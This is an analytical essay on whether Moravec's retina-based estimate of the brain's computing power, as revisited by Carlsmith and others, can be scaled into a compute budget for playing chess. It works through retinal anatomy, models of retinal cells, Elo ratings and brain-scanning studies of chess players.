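# Can an estimate of computing power based on the retina set a compute budget for a narrow task such as chess?

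## The question and the quantities it involves

Several researchers have estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. One well-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with robot-vision programs that do similar work and estimated the retina's computing power at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

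People use their brains for many things, while a computer program often has only one job. Chess is the natural test case because Moravec cited the 1997 victory of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov in support of his figure. If the retina is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS and the brain to 100 million, how many MIPS should a machine need to play chess as well as a given person? An obvious way to answer is to find out how much of the brain the player uses and apply the same ratio of MIPS to brain tissue. That calculation is easy, but it is harder to say what the result measures.

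Moravec wanted to predict when cheap machines would match the brain's computing power. He charted how much computing power $1,000 had bought from 1900 onwards and compared the trend with his estimate for the brain, which gave a date in the 2020s. An earlier version, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled up from the retina by counting neurons. It gave 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later figure, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed in about 2020 or 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods of making such estimates for a grant-maker, then named Open Philanthropy, that wanted to know when AI systems would do various human tasks. The estimates vary widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists one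 below 10^15 operations per second and others of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, the last three for imitating the brain at increasing levels of detail. A forecaster can tolerate some of this variation because computers improve quickly. Moravec estimated that their speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months in the 1980s and 1990s, and at that pace a tenfold error in the brain figure moves the date by only three to five years. In a compute budget for one program, the same error makes the budget wrong by a factor of ten, and setting the budget also requires knowing how much of the brain the task uses.

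### The retina and the units of computing speed

Moravec's *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) describes the retina as paper-thin, with about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Some respond to light, others connect and compare these responses, and about a million ganglion cells send the results to the brain, each along its own fibre of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in light across one patch of the image or changes in that light over time, which roughly correspond to edges and movements. Robot-vision programs also look for edges and movements, so they can be compared with the retina. Most of the brain can't be compared with programs in this way because, as Carlsmith notes, neuroscientists do not know what high-level task most of its circuits perform.

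An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory or checking whether two numbers are equal. A million MIPS is 10^12 instructions per second, and Moravec's figure for the brain is 10^14. The unit is crude, since one instruction on one kind of processor can do the work of several on another. Most later estimates instead use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which count additions, multiplications and similar operations on numbers stored as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Instructions don't convert to FLOP at a fixed rate. When Carlsmith compares Moravec's estimate with the others, he treats one calculation as about one FLOP and gets 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales up from the retina by mass, volume, neurons, synapses (the connections between neurons)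 or energy use.

Rating a brain in MIPS requires a convention, because a brain is not a general-purpose computer. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec rates a thing by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. He applies the same convention to special-purpose hardware, rating Deep Blue's chess chips at 3 million MIPS, but only for chess. The machine's general-purpose part could manage only about a thousand MIPS. He adds that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one built for a single job. A chess budget in MIPS is therefore a budget for a general-purpose computer, and a purpose-built one might need much less hardware.

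Neither unit measures memory. Moravec thought that about one megabyte of memory per MIPS was right for machines that work at a human pace, so a million-MIPS chess machine would have about a million megabytes. Carlsmith assumes that enough memory is available.

### Chess programs and playing strength

A classic chess program chooses a move by search. It generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function, which is a rule or a neural network, then scores the final position of each line without looking further ahead. The program plays the move that leads to the best score it can get against the opponent's best replies.

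A faster computer examines more positions in the same time and usually plays better as a result. The compute needed for chess is therefore undefined until one specifies how well the computer should play.

Chess players measure playing strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), describes its scale as arbitrary, and only differences between ratings have meaning. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average scores, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Players with equal ratings should each average 0.50 points per game. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.92. To update a player's rating each month, the federation subtracts the expected score from the actual score for each game, adds up the results, and multiplies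 the sum by a constant, which is 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A player with that constant who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 7.6 points, because the player's expected score was 0.24.

Kasparov's rating passed 2800 in 1997. A rating depends entirely on results against particular opponents, so 2800 among human grandmasters may not mean the same strength as 2800 on a list of programs that play only one another. Matching a program to a person by rating therefore requires checking which opponents each rating is based on.

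### Task share, tissue budget and program budget

Three quantities do most of the work in what follows. The *task share* is the fraction of the brain that a person uses for a task. The *tissue budget* is the computing power that the retina-based estimate assigns to that much brain:

tissue budget = computing power per cubic centimetre × cubic centimetres used

Moravec gives the human brain 1,500 cubic centimetres, so the first factor is

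100,000,000 MIPS ÷ 1,500 cubic centimetres ≈ 67,000 MIPS per cubic centimetre.

A player who used 15 cubic centimetres of tissue for chess, a task share of 1%, would have a tissue budget of about a million MIPS. With 150 cubic centimetres, the budget would be about 10 million MIPS. Both volumes are invented to illustrate the formula. The budget is proportional to the volume of tissue, so any percentage error in the volume produces the same percentage error in the budget.

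The formula also assigns the same computing power to every cubic centimetre of the brain, but a task's share of the brain can be measured by volume or by number of neurons, and the two can give very different budgets. By Carlsmith's figures, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in about 10% of its volume. An imaginary task that used only the cerebellum would have a budget of 10 million MIPS if one scaled by volume, and 80 million if one divided the same total by neurons.

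The *program budget* is the compute that an actual program uses to do the task at a stated level of skill. It is measured by running code, whereas the tissue budget is calculated from anatomy and a conversion factor, and the definitions don't require the two to agree. Arithmetic is the extreme case. Moravec puts a person's general-purpose calculating ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. If someone doing long division uses one cubic centimetre of brain, the tissue budget is 67,000 MIPS, but a computer executing one suitable instruction per second would match that person's speed. The two budgets then differ by a factor of more than 60 billion. The gap may be much smaller for chess, but the example shows that a tissue budget can't be treated as a prediction of how much compute a program will need.

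### Enough, least and actually used

Someone who says that chess takes a million MIPS could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a million MIPS is enough, that anything less is too little, or that the player's brain uses a million MIPS on the game.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between "enough" and "least". Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of is an old one nearby. If it is brick, you can count its bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. Either way, you may become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you still won't know whether a cleverer design would need half as many, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. Moravec's comparison of the retina with robot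 vision is like the conversion from steel to bricks. If it is sound and carries over to other tissue, then a compute budget for chess estimated from tissue is enough, given the right software. That is a large condition, because the budget can be enough in this sense even if nobody knows how to write the software.

To show that a compute budget is the minimum for a task, one would have to rule out every program that needs less computing power, including those nobody has thought of. A single such program that performs equally well would refute the claim, though the budget would still be enough for the task. The brain may use close to the minimum for some tasks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks at which the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Chess seems unlikely to be one of them. Moravec pictured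 human abilities as a landscape in which the high peaks are skills that long mattered for survival, such as moving about, coordinating hand and eye, and dealing with other people, and he put chess in the foothills, just above arithmetic.

The computing power the brain *actually uses* is the least clear of the three quantities, because neurons do not execute instructions. Asking for it is like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is "equivalent" to, a question Carlsmith regards as ill-posed until someone says more about what they want to know. One way to say more is to ask how many operations it would take to emulate the tissue, reproducing what it does internally. The answer then depends on the level of detail, and it can differ greatly from the amount of useful work being done. Carlsmith tries this on the V100, a chip common in machine learning, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and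 a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. An investigator who did not understand the chip, and who allowed one operation per transistor per tick, would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000.

Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, and he did not claim to be emulating individual neurons. His total works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. The figure of 67,000 MIPS per cubic centimetre can therefore at best support a claim about how much computing power is enough.

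### Rates, totals and training

MIPS and FLOP/s are rates, measured in instructions or floating-point operations per second, but the computation needed to choose a chess move is a total number of operations. The notation is easy to confuse because Carlsmith uses "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOP/s" for a speed.

A computing rate multiplied by time gives an amount of computation. FIDE requires that each side have at least 120 minutes, assuming a 60-move game, for a game to count towards the ratings of players at 2400 or above. This works out to two minutes a move, in which a computer running at a million MIPS executes 1.2 × 10^14 instructions. By Moravec's figure of about 16,000 instructions for each position that an ordinary chess program examines, that is enough for 7.5 billion positions. A computer a tenth as fast could examine the same positions and find the same move, but it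 would need twenty minutes. It would lose on time over the board but would do well in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move. A program budget in MIPS therefore needs to specify a time per move as well as a rating. A tissue budget also needs a time per move, because a player uses the same brain in a two-hour game and a five-minute game but plays worse in the five-minute game.

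Training a system takes computation beyond what is needed to run it. ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images, uses about 10^10 FLOPs on each image, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of about 10^19 for training it, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played some 5 million games against itself during training. In 1998, Moravec expected that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, would do the learning once and copy the results into many less powerful machines.

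The tissue budget estimates the computing power the player's brain uses while choosing a move, and leaves out the years of study that shaped that brain. The fair comparison is with the computing power a finished program uses during a game. This leaves out a very large computation for a program that learned its evaluation function by playing itself. When programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, it leaves out mostly their working hours, which are not measured in MIPS.

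## Estimating the computing power of brain tissue from the retina

Moravec's figure of 67,000 MIPS per cubic centimetre depends on the computing power needed to do the retina's work and on how many times the retina would fit into the brain. The computing power needed depends on what the program must reproduce, and estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. The retina's size can be measured, but Moravec got it wrong by enough to change a compute budget for chess about tenfold.

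### What the retina's work would cost a program

Moravec allowed one edge or movement detection for each of the optic nerve's million fibres, about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so

1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

A hundred instructions is a small number. To compare one point of an image with the five-by-five block around it, a program has to fetch 25 values, multiply each by a weight and add up the results, which already takes about 75 instructions. According to Carlsmith, the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate. The fibre count is also sound, since Kolb's *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina* lists anatomists' counts from about 565,000 to 1.2 million.

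The instruction count and the image rate are less certain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred", though he still put the total at only "over 1,000 MIPS". Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures, but Moravec acknowledged in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. If a detection takes 300 instructions and the program has to repeat it 50 times a second, doing the retina's work requires 15,000 MIPS.

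The retina also does more than detect edges and movements. Carlsmith lists several computations that Moravec left out, including anticipating where a moving object will be, signalling that an expected flash has failed to appear, adapting to different light levels and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. Moravec's five kinds of neuron are broad classes, which *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) divides into about 100 types. About 40 of these are types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit leading back to the light detectors. The extra types don't change Moravec's fibre count, which already includes every fibre in the optic nerve, but they may raise the number of instructions needed to compute each fibre's signal.

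Meister's standard model gives some idea of what those instructions would be. Bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light detectors towards the ganglion cells, each take a weighted sum of the light that has recently fallen on nearby points:

bipolar signal = sum of (weight × light), over nearby points and recent moments.

The signal then passes through a nonlinear step, which in the simplest case replaces negative values with zero. A ganglion cell adds up what it receives from many bipolar cells:

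ganglion signal = sum of (weight × bipolar signal after the nonlinear step).

Different weights in the model produce different types of ganglion cell. Some phenomena require extra terms for amacrine cells, which inhibit their neighbours, but Meister says that researchers rarely need the full model. Its operations are multiplication, addition and comparison with zero, which a robot-vision program also uses. Moravec's analogy between the retina and such programs therefore looks better now than it could have in 1998, even though his list of the retina's functions was too short.

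Natural scenes are harder to model than laboratory stimuli such as spots and moving bars. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reviews attempts to predict how ganglion cells respond. Models with a single weighted sum fail on natural scenes. Two-layer models can predict responses to still photographs flashed onto the retina, but moving scenes seem to need at least three layers. Deep neural networks have been the most successful models so far, and estimates of the retina's computing power based on them are much higher.

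### Network models of retinal cells

Carlsmith worked out how much computation two such networks need. One is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained it in 2019 to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. One of its developers, the neurobiologist Stephen Baccus, went through its arithmetic layer by layer in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020).

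The network takes in the latest 40 frames, each 50 by 50 pixels, spaced 10 milliseconds apart. Its first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 by 15 pixels in all 40 frames. Applying a filter once therefore takes 9,000 multiplications and about as many additions. The network applies each filter at 36 by 36 positions, so the first layer takes 187 million operations. The second layer adds about 10 million, and the last layer adds 10,816 for each ganglion cell. The network repeats this every 10 milliseconds, so it needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

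Most of that work is shared between cells. Baccus calculated that predicting 2,500 cells instead of one would raise the total only to 22.4 billion FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^7 and multiplies by a million ganglion cells to get 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina. The other network, which Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017, is recurrent, so it takes its own previous state as input at each step. Carlsmith estimates that it needs 10^5 operations every 0.83 milliseconds. He was less sure how many cells one copy of this network could serve, so he assumed one cell per copy, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

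These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's, partly because they are for a different task. A robot has to locate edges, while these networks have to predict how strongly a particular cell will fire from one moment to the next. Someone building an artificial retina would need those predictions, because the device would have to send the brain the signals it normally receives from the eye.

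Another part of the gap probably comes from unnecessary computation in the convolutional network. The first layer accounts for about 95% of the network's arithmetic, and the amount depends on how the designers built it. If each filter could be split into a spatial part and a temporal part without losing accuracy, applying it once would take 225 + 40 = 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. Carlsmith makes a similar point by comparing the network with an image classifier that runs on about 10^10 FLOP/s. The classifier takes in 60 times as many values and names the objects in the picture, which the retina cannot do. He found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out should increase the computation required by a factor of 10,000 or more.

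A network can also predict a cell's output without working the way the cell does. Virgili and Marre describe a deep network that correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond when one flash is missing from a regular series. From the network's internals, its developers suggested that the response came from a combination of bipolar cells with different timing. Later work found that the key component was an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. Since very different networks can fit the same recordings, the size of any one of them is weak evidence of the minimum computation needed.

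Baccus thought that a fairly small network, with something like one simple unit per cell, would probably be enough for the whole retina, and that adding some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms could make his models simpler. But his laboratory had not yet tested dim light or checked whether the model reproduced correlations between cells. The model's predictions correlated with a cell's response 85 to 90% as well as the cell's responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus correlated with one another. Baccus warned that this score ignores what a signal means, so a model could miss a tiger in the bushes and still score nearly as well.

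The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, made an estimate between these extremes. Sarpeshkar put the retina's synapses at about a billion and assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, for a total of about 10^10 FLOP/s. At the 100 updates a second that Baccus's network uses, the total would be 10^11. Carlsmith found little justification for the assumption and did not know where the synapse count came from, so this is only a rough guide. Moravec's way of counting is more relevant to a chess budget, because the budget concerns the move the player finds and not the timing of nerve signals. However, 1,000 MIPS covers only part of what the retina does.

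### The size of the retina

Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by volume, using a ratio of 100,000. He described the retina as "less than a centimeter square and a half-millimeter thick". At exactly those dimensions it would occupy 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain would be only 30,000 times as large. A ratio of 100,000 requires a retina of 0.015 cubic centimetres, which at that thickness would be about five and a half millimetres on a side. In 2000 he gave different dimensions, a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, and estimated about 50,000 MIPS per gram of tissue. That estimate fits the retinal weight of 0.02 grams that Carlsmith found in a later article by Moravec.

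Kolb gives the retina's area as 1,094 square millimetres, or about 11 square centimetres. This figure is based on an eyeball 22 millimetres across, which has an inner surface of 1,521 square millimetres, 72% of it covered by the retina. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, also records a separate calculation of 1,065 square millimetres, which excludes the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Moravec's area was too small by a factor of more than ten.

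His thickness was too large, which offsets some of the error. Kolb also describes the retina loosely as half a millimetre thick, but the measurements on the same page range from 0.08 millimetres at the outer edge to 0.32 millimetres at the rim of the fovea, the small central pit that gives the sharpest vision. Over the whole area, these thicknesses would give volumes of 0.09 and 0.35 cubic centimetres. Sarpeshkar's average thickness of 0.16 millimetres gives 0.175 cubic centimetres, about 1/8,600 of the brain's volume.

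The estimate for the retina remains 1,000 MIPS, because Moravec derived it from the number of fibres. But that computing power is now spread through far more tissue, so each cubic centimetre computes less. With Sarpeshkar's thickness, the estimate for the whole brain falls from 100 million MIPS to 8.6 million. The extreme thicknesses give 17 million and 4.3 million, and since the true average thickness must lie between them, a range of about 5 to 15 million MIPS is reasonable.

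Carlsmith's range for the ratio of volumes, 4,000 to 100,000, includes this result but is wider than the anatomy allows. The upper end comes from Moravec and the lower end from Sarpeshkar, who put the retina's area at 2,500 square millimetres and therefore its volume at 0.4 cubic centimetres. That area is larger than the whole inner surface of a 22-millimetre eyeball.

### Scaling by neurons, synapses or energy

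Moravec used neuron counts before he used volume. In 1988 he counted neurons to estimate the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second, which implies that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. His 1998 paper gives counts of 100 billion neurons for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of only 1,000. At that ratio, the brain would need 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the figure in the paper.

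A good reason to prefer the ratio of 10,000 is that it leaves out the retina's light detectors, whose work a robot's camera does. They make up nearly all of the retina's 100 million neurons, and Baccus put the other cells at something like 10 million. Moravec's 100 instructions only process an image that the camera has already captured. If one counts only the retinal neurons that do this processing, the brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, and its budget is 10 million MIPS.

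That is close to the 8.6 million that the measured volume gives. The agreement is partly luck, because the neuron count leaves out the light detectors while the volume includes them. Still, much of the apparent conflict between the neuron-based and volume-based estimates came from using too small a volume for the retina. Moravec explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had switched measures because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. They are, but his 1998 figures implied that the average brain neuron was 100 times as large and performed 1,000 instructions per second, compared with 10 for the average retinal neuron. With the measured retinal volume, the average brain neuron is about nine times as large and performs about 86 instructions per second.

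Scaling by synapses or energy use gives different estimates. Carlsmith takes the brain to have between 100,000 and a million times as many synapses as the retina, which would put it at 100 million to a billion MIPS. Synapses are an attractive measure because they are where neurons affect one another, but this estimate depends on Sarpeshkar's unexplained count of a billion synapses in the retina. Energy use gives a ratio of about 4,000 and a budget of 4 million MIPS. That budget relies on Sarpeshkar's figure for the size of the retina, which is too large, and a smaller figure would raise it.

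### Sandberg's objections and Moravec's reply

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, argued that one should compare neurons instead of volumes. He thought the retina may be a poor sample of brain tissue because it is highly optimized and has a fairly uniform, repetitive structure. It also has to be flat to work, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, appears to be a dense three-dimensional network and could have much more computing power.

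Sandberg then got the direction of the correction wrong. He gave the brain 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be 10 or 100 times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by these ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the brain, so by his own reasoning Moravec's figure was 10 to 100 times too large.

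Sandberg also made a separate estimate, which was a hundred times Moravec's total. He grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons, took the number of columns as roughly 10^8, and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the cortex would need 10^10 MIPS. The result is sensitive to rounding. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 300 million columns, and because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, using the unrounded figure would make the result nine times as high.

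Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing program to compare it with. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favour whichever arrangement computes more in the available space. He suggested that a single neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

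This is a reasonable argument against counting neurons, but it doesn't show that every cubic centimetre of the brain does an equal amount of computing. Selection acts on the whole animal, and a region can be worth its space because it stores memories or carries signals over long distances. Moravec accepted that his figure for the brain could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that it may pack in more computation than ordinary brain tissue. He also accepted that the figure could be too low, because tissue that doesn't have to let light through may have allowed evolution to find better designs. He rejected Sandberg's count of signals because he thought the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

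### How typical the retina is

Carlsmith put the same question to three retina specialists some twenty years later. None of them dismissed the idea of scaling up from the retina. Asked whether neurons in the cortex would take about as much computation to model as neurons in the retina, Baccus answered "maybe" and said one might expect a comparison by volume to work. Many computations that researchers had attributed to the cortex turned out to occur first in the retina. But Baccus also noted that a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, and that the cortex has a lot of feedback between regions, while signals in the retina flow mostly in one direction. Feedback could make the exact timing of signals important. If a model had to update every millisecond instead of every ten, it would need ten times as much computation, though Baccus thought there might be ways to keep track of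 timing that need less.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister did not consider the retina especially simple, pointing to its intricate circuits and its roughly hundred types of cell. Modeling some cortical neurons takes two simple units where a retinal neuron would take one, but that only doubles the computation. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He expected machines to match human performance with less computing power, because the brain uses large numbers of neurons to represent a single quantity, probably to compensate for noisy synapses, and silicon chips don't have that problem.

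E.J. Chichilnisky, whose laboratory is developing an artificial retina, was more cautious. The notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) record his view that the retina is a very reasonable starting hypothesis for the rest of the brain, but that "the data on the retina aren't in". His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion nerve impulses from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might not be enough. Nobody could yet reproduce every impulse under every condition. He also thought the hard part of replicating what the brain does is organizing the software, not finding the hardware.

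Carlsmith adds that the retina is probably less plastic than the rest of the brain, meaning experience changes it less. He considers this difference especially important because a budget derived from the retina may leave out the computation needed for learning. This matters less for a chess player than for a whole mind, since most of the player's learning took place before the game began. The specialists' comments therefore give some support to treating a retina-based figure as sufficient for other tissue, within perhaps a factor of ten, but no support to treating it as the minimum.

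### The range for the whole brain

Carlsmith's range for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s when based on Moravec's 1,000 MIPS, and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s when based on the two network models. He considers the network figures only weak evidence that the brain needs that much computing power, and he gives all estimates of this kind less weight than those based on the brain's neurons and synapses. Those range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. With the measured anatomy, Moravec's method gives about 10^13 FLOP/s, at the bottom of that range.

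Carlsmith also gave rough probabilities for the computing power needed to run a model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse:

| Least computing power needed (FLOP/s) | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

Moravec's programs would not model individual neurons, so they could need less than any of these models without contradicting Carlsmith.

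Newer estimates have not narrowed the range, and they don't start from the retina. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s and a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says there is "no canonical answer" to how much computation a brain does. The bottom of Sharma's range counts only the signals that cross synapses, and adding the processing inside neurons raises the figure. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is an upper limit for that kind of model, because it assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron at each step and has every neuron firing at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, takes 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient.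 The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) places the computing needed for detailed emulation of a human brain within the capacity of a very large computing cluster.

### Computing power per cubic centimetre

The last column of the table below is each whole-brain total divided by 1,500 cubic centimetres. It counts one instruction as one FLOP so that the network models can be compared with Moravec's estimate. The rows for neurons, synapses and energy are averages over the whole brain. The neuron average is misleading for most regions because so many neurons are in the cerebellum. Outside the cerebellum, a cubic centimetre has only about 22% of the average number of neurons, so a compute budget based on neuron count falls in the same proportion.

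The hypothetical player who uses 15 cubic centimetres of brain tissue for chess has a compute budget of about 86,000 MIPS, rather than a million, when the estimate uses the retina's measured size and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres.

| Retina's cost and scaling measure | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain (operations per second) | MIPS per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina** | | | |
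| Volume, Moravec's 1998 ratio | 100,000 | 10^14 | 67,000 |
| Mass, with Moravec's 0.02-gram retina | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 50,000 |
| Volume, retina exactly 1 cm square and 0.5 mm thick | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 | 20,000 |
| Volume, measured area, 0.08 mm thick | 17,000 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 11,000 |
| Volume, measured area, 0.16 mm thick | 8,600 | 8.6 × 10^12 | 5,700 |
| Volume, measured area, 0.32 mm thick | 4,300 | 4.3 × 10^12 | 2,900 |
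| Neurons, without light detectors | 10,000 | 10^13 | 6,700 |
| Neurons, with light detectors | 1,000 | 10^12 | 670 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 2,700 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 67,000 to 670,000 |
| **Network models of retinal cells** | | | |
| Convolutional network, measured area, 0.16 mm thick | 8,600 | 8.6 × 10^16 | 57 million |
| Recurrent network, measured area, 0.16 mm thick | 8,600 | 8.6 × 10^17 | 570 million |

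## Estimating how much of the brain a chess player uses

A compute budget for chess requires an estimate of the volume of brain tissue used, as well as the computing power per cubic centimetre. Anatomists can remove a retina and measure it, but the tissue used for chess has no visible edge. Researchers have been scanning chess players since the 1990s, mostly to learn which regions matter, so any estimate of the volume has to rely on the few sizes they report.

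The answer also depends on what "uses" means. It could mean the tissue that becomes more active during a game, the tissue that years of training have changed, or only the tissue whose loss would make the player worse. These definitions don't cover the same tissue. For example, the visual cortex is active in anyone who looks at a chessboard, but some masters can play several opponents at once without seeing the boards. Chess also shares tissue with other tasks, such as recognizing faces and planning journeys, so one has to decide how much of that tissue to count towards chess.

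### Tissue that becomes more active

Paolo Nichelli and colleagues published an early scanning study of chess in *Nature* in 1994. The Independent reported that they showed slides to ten right-handed tournament players and recorded their brain activity with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the brain. *The architecture of the chess player's brain* (Hänggi, Brütsch and colleagues, 2014) lists the regions that Nichelli's team linked to chess, including the premotor cortex (which helps prepare movements), part of the parietal lobe (towards the back of the head) and visual areas in the occipital lobe (behind the parietal lobe).

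Most later studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the oxygen content of the blood. Atherton, Zhuang and colleagues (2003), in *A functional MRI study of high-level cognition. I. The game of chess*, scanned novices while they analysed chess positions and while they did a spatial task with similar pictures. Chess produced more activity than the spatial task in the upper frontal lobes, the parietal lobes and the occipital lobes on both sides of the brain, and in a few small areas on the left only. In the chess players whom Hänggi and colleagues measured, the grey matter of the cortex, which contains its nerve cells, filled about 528 cubic centimetres, so activity in "the frontal and parietal lobes" could mean a few cubic centimetres or a few hundred.

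Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) give sizes for two brain areas in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*. They scanned eight experts, with an average Elo rating of 2108, and 15 novices who played occasionally for fun. Participants decided whether a board held exactly four knights and bishops. Half of the positions came from master games, and the other half had pieces on random squares. In a control task, participants decided whether there were exactly 15 pieces of any kind, which takes no knowledge of chess. Experts took about half as long as novices to count the knights and bishops, but they were no faster at the control task.

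In the experts, two small areas on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to normal positions than to random ones. The novices showed no such difference. The areas contained 16 and 6 voxels, the small blocks into which the researchers divided the brain, and each voxel was a cube 3 millimetres wide:

22 voxels × 27 cubic millimetres = 594 cubic millimetres, or about 0.6 cubic centimetres.

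At Moravec's 67,000 MIPS per cubic centimetre, this much tissue has a budget of 40,000 MIPS. That budget covers, at best, noticing familiar arrangements of pieces, because nobody in the scanner had to choose a move. Several other areas were also more active in experts than in novices. Bilalić and colleagues linked those on the sides of the brain to recognizing individual pieces. They attributed the frontal ones to faster counting and preparing to press a button, so including them would add processing to the chess budget that was needed only because of how the experiment was designed.

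Two further studies suggest that skilled players activate more of the brain. Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011), in *It Takes Two*, showed sixteen players a three-by-three board and asked them to tell a knight from a rook, or to say whether a piece was giving check. Areas on the left side of the brain responded in both experts and novices, but experts also used the matching areas on the right more than novices did. Bilalić, Turella and colleagues (2012), in *Expertise modulates the neural basis of context dependent recognition of objects*, again found that experts used the same regions as novices and some additional ones. If "uses" means "activates", an estimate of the share of the brain used for chess must state the player's rating, just as a compute budget for a chess program must state the program's.

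In 2011 Xiaohong Wan and colleagues scanned professional players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as they tried to find the best next move very quickly. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where the team worked, links this fast response to the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, and reports that activity there rose and fell with activity in the precuneus, a region of the parietal lobe. When the researchers subtracted the activity produced by a simple sensory and motor task, only activity in the head of the caudate remained, as a figure reproduced by Medical Xpress (2011) shows. According to RIKEN, amateurs showed activity only in the cortex, and so did the professionals when a problem required longer thought.

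A later experiment suggests that practice produces this caudate activity. *Brain correlates of developing intuition* (Bownds, 2013) reports that researchers trained novices at a simple board game for 15 weeks. Activity in the head of the caudate grew as the novices got better at finding moves quickly, and novices with more of this activity played better.

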